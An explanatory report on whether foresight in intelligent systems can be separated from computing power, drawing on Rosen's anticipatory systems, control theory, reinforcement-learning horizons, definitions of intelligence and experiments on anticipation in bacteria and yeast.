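# Can the anticipation of changing conditions be separated from computing power in intelligent systems?

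## What do "anticipation" and "computing power" mean?

In the study of intelligent systems, anticipation means changing present behaviour because of a condition expected later. A driver who brakes before a bend anticipates, and so does a heating controller that starts the boiler before anyone is up. Biologists, psychologists, control engineers and AI researchers have all studied anticipation, often under other names. Computing power is the stock of operations and memory available to a system. The two are related because prediction usually takes calculation, and a faster machine can examine more possible futures before it has to act. Some writers nevertheless hold that they are separate capacities. If they are right, designers would have to build and measure foresight separately, rather than expect it to come with a big enough computer.

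### Anticipation with a model and without one

The best-known definition comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen (2012), in *Anticipatory Systems*, a book that first appeared in 1985, defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its state now in accord with what the model predicts for a later instant. He came to the model by way of a puzzle. Taken strictly, an anticipatory system would be one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and scientists had long ruled such systems out, because a cause cannot come after its effect. The model removes the difficulty. It exists in the present, it runs ahead of the thing it models, and its output does the causing. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, accordingly holds that such systems do not violate causality. (Rosen also came to argue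 that no computation captures a living system in full, which is a much stronger claim than the definition needs.)

Rosen's definition does not require the model to be accurate, because he wanted to know what follows from model-based behaviour in general. That suits a general theory, but comparing anticipation with computing power also requires a measure of how well a system anticipates, which the definition does not include.

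*Anticipatory Behavior*, the introduction to a 2003 volume on learning systems, gives a looser definition that covers any behaviour that depends on predictions, expectations or beliefs about future states, including learning and internal preparation as well as outward action. An even broader usage drops the need for predictions and counts a system as anticipating if it acts suitably for a later condition, whatever it contains. For example, in her preface to the second edition of Rosen's book, his daughter Judith Rosen describes the native plants of western New York, which start to go dormant in mid to late August, long before the frost, in response to cues such as changing day length. She attributes this response to a model encoded in the plant's organisation. A sceptic would accept her description of what the plant does but call it a reflex that natural selection has tied to a convenient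 cue.

The broad sense of anticipation is better for a question about computing power, because it does not assume that anticipation requires calculation. It does risk counting too much as anticipation. A plant that sheds its leaves in a July drought may also be readier for winter, but only by accident. Plants have the August response to shortening days because winters have followed such days for a very long time and killed the plants that lacked it, so the later condition is part of the explanation of the behaviour. Winter does not explain the shedding in a drought, which is a reaction, meaning a change in response to a condition already present.

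### The cold house

Suppose a house is at 14 °C on a winter morning and must reach 20 °C by 7:00, and its boiler warms it by 3 °C an hour. If someone switches on the thermostat at 7:00, the boiler starts then and the house reaches 20 °C at 9:00, two hours late. A faster chip barely helps. If the old chip takes a second to compare two temperatures and the new one takes a microsecond, the upgrade shortens the two-hour delay by about one second. A controller that starts the boiler at 5:00 warms the house on time, and it needs only one subtraction and one division to work out when to start, (20 − 14) / 3 = 2 hours before 7:00.

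Control engineers call the thermostat a feedback controller. It measures the result, compares it with the target and corrects the difference, so it acts only after an error appears. A feedforward controller acts on a measured or predicted cause before the error appears in the result. Real installations usually combine the two, and the controller in the example could well start the boiler at 5:00 by feedforward and shut it off at 20 °C by feedback. Feedforward overlaps with anticipation but is not quite the same. A sensor on the outside wall that starts the boiler when the air turns cold anticipates a change in the indoor temperature, but it is responding to cold that is already present outdoors.

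The thermostat does worse only because someone left it off. Set to 20 °C all night, it would have had the house warm at 7:00 without any foresight. Reaction is enough if the owner is willing to hold the wanted condition permanently and pay for the fuel. It is also enough if the equipment works faster than the need arises, as a boiler that added 6 °C in a minute would. Anticipation matters when the delay comes from the walls and pipes, because a faster chip cannot shorten it.

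### Four types

Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, divide anticipation into one implicit type and three explicit ones. In implicit anticipation, the system has no representation of the future, but evolution or a designer has shaped its reactive program so that it behaves as if it foresaw what comes next. Examples are the August dormancy and a plain timer that the owner of the cold house set to 5:00.

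Payoff anticipation adds a predicted reward for each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest prediction. Model-free reinforcement learning works this way. It learns by trial and error, storing how much reward each action has brought but nothing about what the action leads to. A heating controller of this kind would learn to start early because early starts had brought high rewards, without storing any facts about boilers or walls.

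In sensory anticipation, predictions of coming inputs support perception. Signals from a moving arm take time to reach the brain, and Butz and colleagues cite experiments and simulations as evidence that people need predicted feedback to keep their movements stable. Comparing the prediction with the signal that arrives also identifies surprising inputs. In state anticipation, predictions of future states guide decisions. The version that needs the least computation simulates only what the system's habits would lead to, and departs from habit if the result looks bad. The extra computation grows linearly. Planning over many alternative futures takes much more computation.

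Payoff anticipation and state anticipation can lead to different behaviour. In one type of experiment, a rat learns that one action brings food pellets and another brings sugar water. The experimenter then makes one of these foods repellent to the rat, outside the apparatus. When the rat is back in the apparatus, with no food being delivered, it less often performs the action that used to bring the repellent food. A system that stored only payoffs could not do this, because the stored value of the action has not changed. The rat needs some link from the action to its particular result. Butz and Hoffmann (2002), in *Anticipations control behavior*, simulated several rat experiments by Colwill and Rescorla and concluded that even in these simple tasks the animals' behaviour went beyond model-free reinforcement learning.

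### Forecasting, planning and the horizon

A forecast is a statement about the future, and it need not change anyone's behaviour. A weather service can predict a hard frost to the degree even if nobody in the town wraps their pipes. Anticipation is acting ahead of a change, such as wrapping the pipes before the frost, and it can happen without a forecast, as it does in the plants. Planning is a form of anticipation in which an agent works out what would follow from different courses of action and chooses among them. A high forecasting score is therefore evidence of one ingredient of anticipation, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster would act on its predictions.

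How far ahead an agent looks is its planning horizon, the number of steps over which it takes consequences into account. A game program that examines six moves ahead has a horizon of six. Researchers in reinforcement learning more often set the horizon softly, with a discount factor g between 0 and 1. A reward that lies k steps away counts at g^k of its face value, and the agent tries to maximise

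r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward. If every reward is 1, the sum comes to 1/(1 − g). The whole endless future then weighs as much as that number of undiscounted steps, and for this reason 1/(1 − g) serves as the effective horizon. With g = 0 it is a single step, and the agent is myopic: only the immediate result of its action counts. With g = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with g = 0.99 about 100. There is no cliff at the hundredth step. At g = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps some 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

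Changing g can reverse an agent's choice between one unit of reward now and ten units in fifty steps. At g = 0.9, the ten units are worth about 0.05 now, so the agent takes the one unit. At g = 0.99, they are worth about 6, so it waits.

The number g sets how much later steps count, not how accurately the agent predicts them. An agent with g = 0.99 and a poor model gives great weight to its own mistakes about step 80. A step also has no fixed length in time. For an agent that decides once a minute, 100 steps take an hour and forty minutes. If a chip ten times as fast lets it decide every six seconds and g stays the same, the horizon shrinks to ten minutes.

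### Which computing power?

Speed is operations per second. Scale is the total number of operations, or the size of the system that carries them out. Memory is how much the system can store. In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, Rovatsos uses the standard terms for the demands of searching through possible futures. Time complexity is the number of steps, and space complexity is the number of intermediate states the program has to keep. A better search strategy can reach the same answer in far fewer steps on the same machine, so the hardware doesn't determine either one.

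Memory can also replace calculation. Instead of dividing, the heating controller could look up the start time in a table with one entry for each whole-degree indoor temperature from 8 to 19 °C, which makes twelve entries. If the start time also depended on which of twenty possible outdoor temperatures it was, the table would need 240 entries, and each further variable would multiply that number again.

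Someone has to fill in the table, which raises the distinction between run-time and prior computation, the one that causes the most trouble in arguments about separation. Run-time computation is work done at the moment of deciding. Prior computation is work that evolution, training or a designer did earlier, whose result the system can now use with little further computation. The timer set to 5:00 makes no prediction in the morning because its owner worked out the time the night before. Rovatsos draws a similar line between the prediction that designers do when they build a system and the prediction that the system does in operation. His main example, AlphaGo, involves a great deal of both. This program, which reached the level of human experts at the board game Go, first trained on 30 million positions from experts' games and then played millions of games against itself. During a match,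 it still evaluated the positions likely to follow from each move. Counting only the computing power it used during the match would leave out most of what made those evaluations good.

Butz and colleagues describe learning systems that rehearse with an internal model while nothing is at stake, update their estimates of what each action is worth, and later simply act on those estimates. They note that an observer can find it hard to distinguish such a system from one that simulates the future on the spot. A decision that takes little computation is therefore weak evidence that the foresight behind it also took little, until someone has checked for computation done earlier.

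### Change within a rule and change of the rule

"Changing conditions" can mean a change in a system's state or a change in the rule that governs it, and the two make very different demands. Suppose the cold house is at 11 °C one morning instead of 14. Its state has changed, but the rule that the boiler adds 3 °C an hour has not. The controller that does the division starts at 4:00 and heats the house in time, while the timer starts at 5:00 as usual and the house is only at 17 °C by seven. Now suppose the boiler ages until it adds only 2 °C an hour. The rule has changed, and an environment where this happens is called non-stationary. Starting from 14 °C, the controller divides by its stored 3, begins at 5:00 and reaches only 18 °C by seven. It divides as quickly and correctly as before, but it needs a way to revise the 3, such as comparing each morning's predicted temperature with the actual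 one.

The garden "annuals" that Judith Rosen describes in the preface to Rosen have the same problem as the aged boiler, but in a more severe form. Many are perennials from places without a hard winter. In New York, they keep flowering until the first freeze kills them, while the native plants beside them have been shutting down for weeks. She writes that nothing inside a model reveals that the system it was encoded from has changed radically. Prior computation saves work as long as the old rule holds, but once the rule fails, the system has to do new work itself or go without a working rule.

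### Four tests of separation

The cold house example shows only that the two concepts are distinct, since we can describe a slow controller that anticipates and a fast one that does not. The problem was chosen so that a single division solves it, and whether anticipation can be separated from computing power in more complex environments remains open. Four kinds of evidence bear on that question, and they support claims of different strength.

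1. Good anticipation with little computing power. A sound case shows that great computing power is not necessary for foresight, at least within that system's range of problems. If evolution or a designer did the work beforehand, the case speaks only about run-time computation.

2. Much computing power with poor anticipation. This shows that computing power is not sufficient. The microsecond thermostat passes too easily, because nobody gave it a clock or a target time. The cases worth having are systems that had the information and the incentive to look ahead, and still failed to.

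3. Differences in anticipation at equal computing power. If two agents match in size, speed and training budget and one of them foresees better, something else made the difference, perhaps its objective, its discount factor or the data it learned from. This is evidence about causes, provided that "equal" covers prior as well as run-time computation.

4. Independent variation of the two across many systems. Single cases are compatible with a strong general link: there are short heavy people and tall light ones, and height still predicts weight. Here one measures both quantities in a whole population. A correlation near zero would mean that knowing a system's computing power gives almost no guide to its foresight. At a correlation of 0.7, computing power would account statistically for about half of the variation in anticipation, with the other half still to explain.

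## What is the argument that foresight is a separate capacity?

Kubryak, Kovalchuk and Bagdasaryan, three researchers in Moscow and St Petersburg, argue that foresight is a separate capacity from computing power. In *Assessment of cognitive characteristics in intelligent systems and predictive ability* (2022), they object to rating computers by calculations per second and AI systems on a single line from weak to strong, because such ratings leave out whether a system can relate what it is about to do to the passage of time. They call this ability "range of vision". They published a longer version of the argument, *Assessment of Cognitive Behavioral Characteristics in Intelligent Systems with Predictive Ability* (2023), in a philosophy journal.

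Proponents illustrate the problem with an Indian folk tale. Three learned Brahmins cross the mountains with a peasant guide and find a dead lion. The peasant warns them not to revive it, but they use their learning to bring it back to life, and only he escapes.

### From fish to a separate capacity

Their evidence comes from animals. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Fish, jellyfish and single-celled protozoa cope with changing conditions every day. Protozoa, for example, escape drying out by crawling towards moisture.
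2. Coping in this way takes anticipation.
3. These organisms have little computing power, and jellyfish and protozoa have nothing like a human brain.
4. If anticipation depended directly on computing power, organisms with so little of it could not anticipate.
5. Therefore anticipation does not depend directly on computing power, and an assessment of an intelligent system should rate it separately.

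Kubryak and colleagues never state the fourth step, but their conclusion needs it. They also qualify the conclusion with "probably". They add that gathering bees into a swarm or transistors into a machine increases computing power but does not by itself give the swarm or machine any relation to time. That seems right, and the thermostat with the microsecond chip is a small example.

The animals are harder to assess. A protozoan that crawls towards moisture may only be reacting to water loss that has already begun. It anticipates if it sets off before it starts to dry, on a cue such as strong light that has regularly come before drying. Someone watching a single cell could not tell the difference. An experimenter would have to give the cue without the drying and see whether the cell still moves, which is roughly how biologists have tested microbes. Kubryak and colleagues cite a review of fish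 cognition, but no experiment on protozoa.

If the protozoan does anticipate, it does so with almost no computation when it sets off, but only because natural selection has already acted on an enormous number of earlier protozoa, eliminating those that dried up. Kubryak and colleagues exclude that prior computation when they write that anticipation does not need gigantic "individual" computing power. The protozoan therefore passes the first test of separation for run-time computation at most.

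The unstated fourth step has a different fault. A jellyfish that anticipates one or two things shows that a little anticipation takes little computing power, but more anticipation may still take more. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, give a reason to expect that it does. On their account, organisms in simple surroundings can be simple, while those whose surroundings change quickly and on several levels at once have to be more complex. A protozoan in a film of water and a person running a farm both cope, but with very different amounts of change, so comparing their anticipation fairly would require giving them the same problem.

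So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that some useful foresight needs little run-time computation, and only if at least some of the animals really do anticipate. We would need measurements to tell whether foresight and computing power rise together beyond that point.

### The two-axis scale

Kubryak and colleagues propose a scale for such assessments with two axes. One is "brute" power, the performance of a system's cognitive tools. The other is "fine" power, which they describe as adequacy, anticipation, and the agent's control over its tools. They place four groups of artificial or collective systems on the scale, in order of falling performance and rising adequacy. They put people in an average position between the learning systems and the symbolic programs.

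| Group | Performance (1 = highest) | Adequacy (1 = highest) | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms with fixed logic | 1 | 5 | Logic defined in advance |
| Learning systems | 2 | 4 | Machine learning and other methods that work on data |
| People | 3 | 3 | Outperformed by the first two groups, but much better at mastering their tools |
| Symbolic AI | 4 | 2 | Narrower outlook, often more stable and easier to interpret |
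| Mass intelligent systems | 5 | 1 | Shared knowledge, with significant inconsistency |

The gaps on the scale are meant as directions for improvement. The P-gap is how much better the tools could perform, and the C-gap is how much more appropriately they could be used. Kubryak and colleagues expect a second generation of systems, made by combining neighbouring groups, to surpass the first. For example, combining people with learning systems gives "augmented intelligence", and combining people with symbolic programs gives decision-support systems.

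The two columns of ranks run in exactly opposite directions, giving a rank correlation of −1. If the ranks were measurements, anyone who knew a system's performance could work out its adequacy, and the scale would completely fail the fourth test of separation. But Kubryak and colleagues placed the groups by judgement, and they could reply that combined systems break this pattern, since a person with a good computer gains performance without losing adequacy. That reply is reasonable, but supporting it would require measuring at least one such combination on both axes, and neither axis has a unit. Performance could be measured in operations per second and, in the cold house, adequacy could be measured by how many minutes a controller misses its 7:00 target by. The 2023 version suggests numerical experiments on the scale as future work.

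The second axis would be hard to measure in one unit because it covers several abilities. Kubryak and colleagues begin with an everyday example of adequacy. Most people know that they can lift 5 kg and not 200 kg, but many feel able to judge epidemiological measures, where their limits are less obvious. Knowing one's limits is valuable, but it's not the same as foresight. A driver who slows down in fog because she knows she cannot see the next bend has excellent control of her tools, though she can see only a very short way ahead. A weather model that forecasts ten days ahead has a long range but no control over how anyone uses it. A single unit would have to rank the driver against the model, and there is no obvious way to do that.

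This mixture places symbolic programs above people in adequacy because the programs are stable and easy to interpret. But a tax program can be stable, with reasoning any accountant can follow, and still apply last year's rules after parliament has changed the law. The list also leaves out the fish, jellyfish and protozoa on which the whole argument rests.

Kubryak and colleagues also describe foresight as a "modulating" force that affects how much a system can achieve with its brute power. Modulation implies that the two interact. The simplest version would be a product,

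effectiveness = performance × foresight

so that a system with performance 100 and foresight 0.2 achieves 20, and one with performance 40 and foresight 0.5 achieves the same. Interaction of this kind does not make the two quantities one. A rectangle's area is its length times its width, and a carpenter can still change either without touching the other. But it does rule out the idea that foresight could do its work regardless of computing power, because with performance at zero the product is zero.

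There may be a tighter link between foresight and computing power. *Assessment of Cognitive Behavioral Characteristics in Intelligent Systems with Predictive Ability* connects low predictive ability with dogmatism, which it explains as having only a small set of predictions about the future. Each further version of the future that an agent considers takes run-time computation, or memory to store it. On that explanation, a system's foresight depends partly on its computing power.

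### Anokhin, Bernstein and Wiener

The idea that prediction is central to behaviour is much older, and Kubryak and colleagues present their work as a continuation of it. The Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin held that an organism forms a prediction at the moment it decides and issues the command to act. In 1968 he wrote that machines that could "look into the future" at every stage of their operation would have a significant advantage over the machines of his day. Nikolai Bernstein, who studied how people coordinate their movements, also explained behaviour by a prediction of reality. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated prediction as necessary for an intelligent machine.

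These men argued that prediction matters, and Anokhin's remark implies that a machine can be a good calculator without it, so computing power isn't sufficient. None of their arguments requires prediction to be independent of computation, and Wiener's own work suggests that it isn't. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which required extrapolating an aircraft's path from its recent positions, and he treated this as a calculation.

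### Is anticipation beyond computation?

Rosen and Mihai Nadin, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, made a much stronger claim than Kubryak and colleagues. If they are right, the kind of anticipation that living things have is completely separate from computing power, and no amount of computing power could give it to a machine.

Rosen's argument starts from wear and tear. A cell turns nutrients into products with the help of enzymes, and enzymes break down. Something has to rebuild them, and whatever does the rebuilding breaks down too. Let f be the metabolism that turns materials a into products b, let Φ be the repair process that makes new f out of those products, and let β be the process that replaces Φ:

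f(a) = b,  Φ(b) = f,  β(f) = Φ

β needs a maker as well, so the list of makers goes on for ever unless something stops it. Rosen stopped it by letting the products b act as β, so that everything that makes something in the organism is also made there. He called this closure to efficient causation ("efficient cause" is Aristotle's term for what brings a thing about) and named such organisations (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to efficient causation, computability and artificial life*, report that biologists do not dispute the closure itself, since a living thing plainly has to generate its own catalysts.

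They do dispute the conclusion Rosen drew from it. In *Life Itself* (1991), he offered a mathematical proof that no computable model of such a closed organisation can exist. A program seems unable to model the circle, because f and Φ must each exist before the other can.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) called this result "Rosen's conjecture" and described its status as uncertain and controversial. To answer it, they wrote the closure in the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions that is one of the standard definitions of what a computer can do (*An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*). In the type-free form of the notation, a function can take any function as its input, including itself, so circular definitions cause no problem. An equation such as f = F(f), which defines f as the result of applying F to f, always has a solution. Programmers rely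 on this whenever they write a procedure that calls itself. Mossio and colleagues concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer simulation of the closure.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, instead attacked the assumptions of Rosen's argument. He reads the argument as assuming that a living system is unchanging over time and independent of the material it is made of. Enactivists sometimes rely on Rosen, but they in particular cannot accept these assumptions, because they understand the mind through an organism's bodily activity.

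Louie defends Rosen, holding that the circularity is a strength of the models because it represents an ambiguity that exists in nature and that computation forbids. On this view, we could not learn the key properties of such a system by simulating it on a computer. Gatherer and Galpin (2013) suggest that many biological networks will turn out to be non-computable if they contain structures like Rosen's, which would be a problem for biologists who predict the behaviour of cells by simulating them. This suggestion is conditional, so it does not settle the dispute.

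The reply by construction looks the stronger to me only in the sense that matters here: it exhibits the thing whose impossibility Rosen claimed.

A lambda-expression is far from a simulated organism, and Mossio and colleagues themselves discuss whether closure captures everything relevant about living systems. But even if Rosen were right about closure, that would not settle the question of anticipation, because his definition of an anticipatory system does not include closure, and the heating controller meets that definition with a single division.

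Nadin closes that gap by tying anticipation to life itself. Nadin (2013), in *The Intractable and the Undecidable*, calls a system "G-complex", after the logician Kurt Gödel, if nobody can describe it both fully and consistently. He holds that all living things are G-complex and nothing else is, that there are no degrees in between, and that anticipation follows from G-complexity. In his formula for an anticipatory system,

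x(t) = f(x(t−α), x(t), x(t+β))

the present state depends on a past state, on itself and on a possible future state. From all this he concludes that no computation in non-living material can simulate the living.

The weak step in the argument is from "undecidable" to "cannot be simulated". A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every case. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can answer that for all programs, but an ordinary computer with enough memory can run any of them step by step. Undecidability limits what one can know in advance about a system's whole future, but it doesn't prevent step-by-step simulation. The formula doesn't support the argument either. If x(t+β) is a possible future that the system represents now, a machine can represent it too. If it is the actual future, the old problem of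 effects coming before their causes returns.

Nadin (2015), in *Anticipation and Creation*, calls anticipation "definitory of the living". By this definition, no machine can anticipate, so no experiment on machines could count for or against separating anticipation from computing power. Other researchers have been less strict. *Predictive and Anticipatory Computing* (2017) describes Daniel Dubois's distinction between weak and strong anticipation as a search for a compromise with Rosen, and mentions MindRACES, a European project that aimed to build anticipatory machines.

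### Foresight bought with computation

The best-known statement of the opposite view is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. He named two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows, search and learning. In this report's terms, search uses run-time computation and learning uses prior computation.

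His chess example is about foresight. Researchers had tried for years to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. It looked further ahead because it could examine more positions. Kubryak and colleagues partly answer this by writing that chess has very little predictive complexity compared with what even small fish face. Chess does have fixed rules and hides nothing from the players. But even on their view, more computing power gives more foresight where the rules are known, and how much more depends on how fast the computation needed for search grows with depth.

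Sutton's lesson is also limited to comparing methods, and the ones that did best could make use of extra computation. He didn't claim that computation produces foresight by itself. A reader can accept his whole essay and still think that foresight requires more than computing power, while expecting most progress in foresight to come from more computing power.

### Definitions of intelligence, with and without resources

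Part of the disagreement comes from what people put into the word "intelligence". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in "Universal Intelligence" (2007), defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments, which have a smaller K, count for more. Because V includes all future rewards, taking one unit of reward now and losing ten later as a result lowers the agent's score. Foresight therefore affects the score, but the formula has no term for computing power. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent has no time limit on its turn. A table of stored answers and a program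 that computes each answer get the same score if they choose the same actions.

This definition separates intelligence from computing power conceptually. In practice, the two are still linked at the top of the scale, because the agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, requires more computation than any computer could perform.

In blog posts from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He measured optimisation power by how small a target a system hits. A system that brings about one of the best k of N possible outcomes has exerted log₂(N/k) bits, so reaching the single best of 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits. Under this definition, a planner that reaches that outcome with a thousand operations is a thousand times as intelligent as one that needs a million.

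*Brute force computation and intelligence* (Nadin, 2023) proposes a similar standard as an axiom, that a machine deserves to be called intelligent only if it does a task with no more energy or data than a living thing would use. Nadin contrasts the human brain, which runs on 20 to 30 watts, with training the language model GPT-3, which took 1.287 gigawatt hours.

That comparison counts different things on each side. At 25 watts, a brain uses about 4.4 megawatt hours in its first twenty years, so GPT-3's training took nearly 300 times as much. But the training figure covers computation done in advance and shared by every copy of the model, while the brain's figure leaves out the evolution that shaped it. Counting only run-time energy can favor the machine. A chess program on a phone beats the best human players while drawing a few watts, less than their brains use.

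Measures that divide foresight by computing power are useful for judging efficiency but not for judging whether the two are separate. If a system doubles its computing power and its foresight stays the same, its score halves only because the denominator has doubled. The fourth test of separation therefore requires separate measures of foresight and computing power.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A faster mind can do more thinking before each deadline, which helps with foresight, but it has no new ways of thinking. Bostrom pointed out that elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, but that non-human animals are severely limited in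 making long-term plans. If the estimate is right, this is a better case for separation than the protozoan, because it combines high computing power with poor foresight. The comparison doesn't show how much of an elephant's brain is available for planning and how much is needed to control a very large body.

### Prediction and its use

All of these views leave it unclear what accurate prediction can achieve by itself. Poth and colleagues start from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself, but they argue that accurate prediction is not enough for adaptive behaviour. An organism also has to fit its predictions to the situation it is in, which they call re-concretisation. For example, crows that hide food use rocks, clumps of grass or river banks, depending on what is there. A ballet dancer who takes up salsa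 can draw on her sense of balance and timing, whereas a language model trained on dance theory can describe the steps but has no feel for momentum or a partner's lead.

Poth and colleagues attribute the difference to the body and its constant exchange with its surroundings, and they describe AI systems as producing an output and then becoming inactive. That description fits a model answering a single question better than an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. They also grant that a model with more parameters loses less of the detail that re-concretisation needs but takes more computation to run, so computing power contributes something even to this ability. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, doubts the argument's starting point and thinks extending predictive processing beyond perception is probably a mistake. If he is right,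 much of an organism's success in changing conditions may come from processes that don't predict anything, so seeing an animal cope doesn't show that it foresaw anything.

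## Can organisms without a brain anticipate change?

Bacteria, yeast and slime mould have no nerve cells, but in several experiments since 2008 they have prepared for a condition that had not yet arrived. To rule out a reaction to the condition itself, the experimenters gave the cells only the cue that preceded it and checked whether they still responded.

A cell can gain from an early start because it has to make new proteins when its food or oxygen changes, and until it has them it grows slowly or stops growing. Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker (2020), in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, compare how long a condition lasts with how long the cell takes to respond. A cell has time to complete its response to a slow change, but if conditions alternate much faster than it can respond, it behaves as if they were constant.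 The changes also have to follow a reliable sequence. In erratic surroundings, according to *Biological Prescience*, some organisms switch between responses at random instead.

### Telling anticipation from reaction

Suppose condition A usually comes before condition B, and cells in A switch on genes they need in B. The cells may be anticipating B, but there are other possible explanations. A and B may require some of the same genes, as different stresses do in yeast. The cell's chemistry may link two sets of genes so that neither can change alone. Or the cells may be switching the genes on and off at random, so that some cells are always ready for B even though none has any information about when B will come.

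Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, a doctoral thesis at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, set out tests to rule out these alternatives. Together with the results of his evolution experiments, they give four criteria:

1. The preparation does no good while A lasts, and preferably costs something. If it helped in A, it would be an ordinary reaction to A.
2. It runs one way. A switches on the genes for B, but B does not switch on the genes for A, because B does not predict A.
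3. It raises fitness. Cells that have been through A grow or survive better in B, and cells that have been through an unrelated condition do not.
4. Cells lose it over the generations if B stops following A.

Loss of the response is the most informative of these because it shows why the cells had it. If they keep it only as long as B follows A, then B is part of the explanation for it, just as winter is part of the explanation for why plants go dormant in August. A link that came from unavoidable chemistry would remain even after B stopped following A.

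### Warm bacteria with plenty of oxygen

When a mammal swallows the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the cell's surroundings warm at once from below 30 °C to 37 °C. Oxygen falls later, as the cell moves down into the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested whether warming alone makes the bacteria act as if oxygen were falling. They grew *E. coli* in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. In some runs they raised the temperature from 25 to 37 °C and kept oxygen high, and in others they removed the oxygen.

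The changes in gene activity after warming correlated with those after the loss of oxygen (r = 0.39). The correlations with the responses to ultraviolet light (−0.06) and osmotic stress (0.11) were much weaker, so the bacteria weren't just showing a general stress response. The warmed bacteria turned down genes for aerobic respiration while the dissolved oxygen was still at 18%, which a reaction to oxygen alone would not explain.

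Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether chemistry forced this link by letting bacteria evolve on a reversed schedule. Oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling, and the phases varied randomly in length so that the bacteria could not adapt to a fixed rhythm. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase rose by more than 50%. The correlation between the two responses fell from 0.53 to 0.19 at 16 minutes after warming, and from 0.39 to 0.06 at 44 minutes. The bacteria could largely lose the link and grow better, so chemistry had not forced it.

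The bacteria did not acquire the opposite link, though. On the new schedule, warming came just before a rise in oxygen. Bacteria that had adapted to this would have responded to warming as they respond to rising oxygen, and the correlation would have become clearly negative. It only fell to about zero, so selection had removed the old anticipation but, by this measure, had not yet produced a new one.

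The case also fails the one-way criterion, because a fall in oxygen switched on heat-shock genes too. In the gut, warmth and low oxygen follow one another and then persist together, and the bacteria may link them for either reason. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, distinguish coordinate regulation, in which a cell links conditions that occur together, from adaptive prediction, in which it links conditions that follow one another. They expect many intermediate forms, and this case looks like one. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also concede that some unknown feature of life in the wild might explain the link.

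### One sugar before another

In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009), Mitchell, Romano and colleagues looked for cases where one environmental change triggers a microbe's response to another, but not the reverse. *E. coli* encounters lactose before maltose as it moves through the gut. According to the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*, lactose partly switched on the genes for digesting maltose as well as those for lactose, but maltose did not switch on the lactose genes.

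Mitchell then tested whether this preparation helped the bacteria. They grew better on maltose if they had been in lactose first. Exposure to the sugars in the reverse order gave no benefit, nor did exposure to other sugars before maltose. He also examined strains that had evolved with repeated exposure to lactose but no maltose afterwards. In these strains, lactose no longer switched on the maltose genes, which suggests that switching them on early is a burden when no maltose follows.

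The second organism in the study was wine yeast. As it ferments grape juice, the juice heats up and alcohol accumulates. When the sugar runs out, the yeast switches to respiration and has to survive oxidative damage. Mitchell found that more cells survived when he applied the stresses in this natural order than when he reversed them, and that stresses unrelated to wine-making gave no such protection. Yeast that had been exposed to an early stress already had active genes for coping with a later one. A team member emphasises in the Weizmann Institute's *Bacteria can plan ahead* that this is not a generalised stress response.

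Brunke and Hube describe similar cases among disease-causing microbes. Late in an infection, the cholera bacterium switches on genes for breaking down chitin, the material in crustacean shells, which should benefit it only once it is back in the water. The fungus *Candida albicans* strengthens its defences against oxidative stress at the glucose levels found in blood, where immune cells may soon attack it. Baker's yeast, a relative that has no history of facing immune cells in blood, turns down most of its stress genes in glucose.

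### What preparation costs

In a mixture of glucose and galactose, yeast eats the glucose first, then often stops growing for hours while it switches on the genes for using galactose. Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, measured this pause in 43 strains from different habitats and found that it ranged from zero to nine hours. The galactose genes began to switch on three hours before the glucose ran out in BC187, a strain with a short pause, and 1.7 hours after it ran out in YJM978, a strain with a long one.

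When the two strains grew together, BC187 fell behind by 0.17 doublings an hour while it was preparing, and gained 0.38 doublings an hour after the glucose was gone. From these rates one can estimate how reliable a cue has to be. If the two phases last equally long and the shortage follows with probability p, preparing pays when

p × 0.38 > 0.17

or when p is above about 0.45. A strain whose glucose supply is usually topped up before it runs out would do better to wait.

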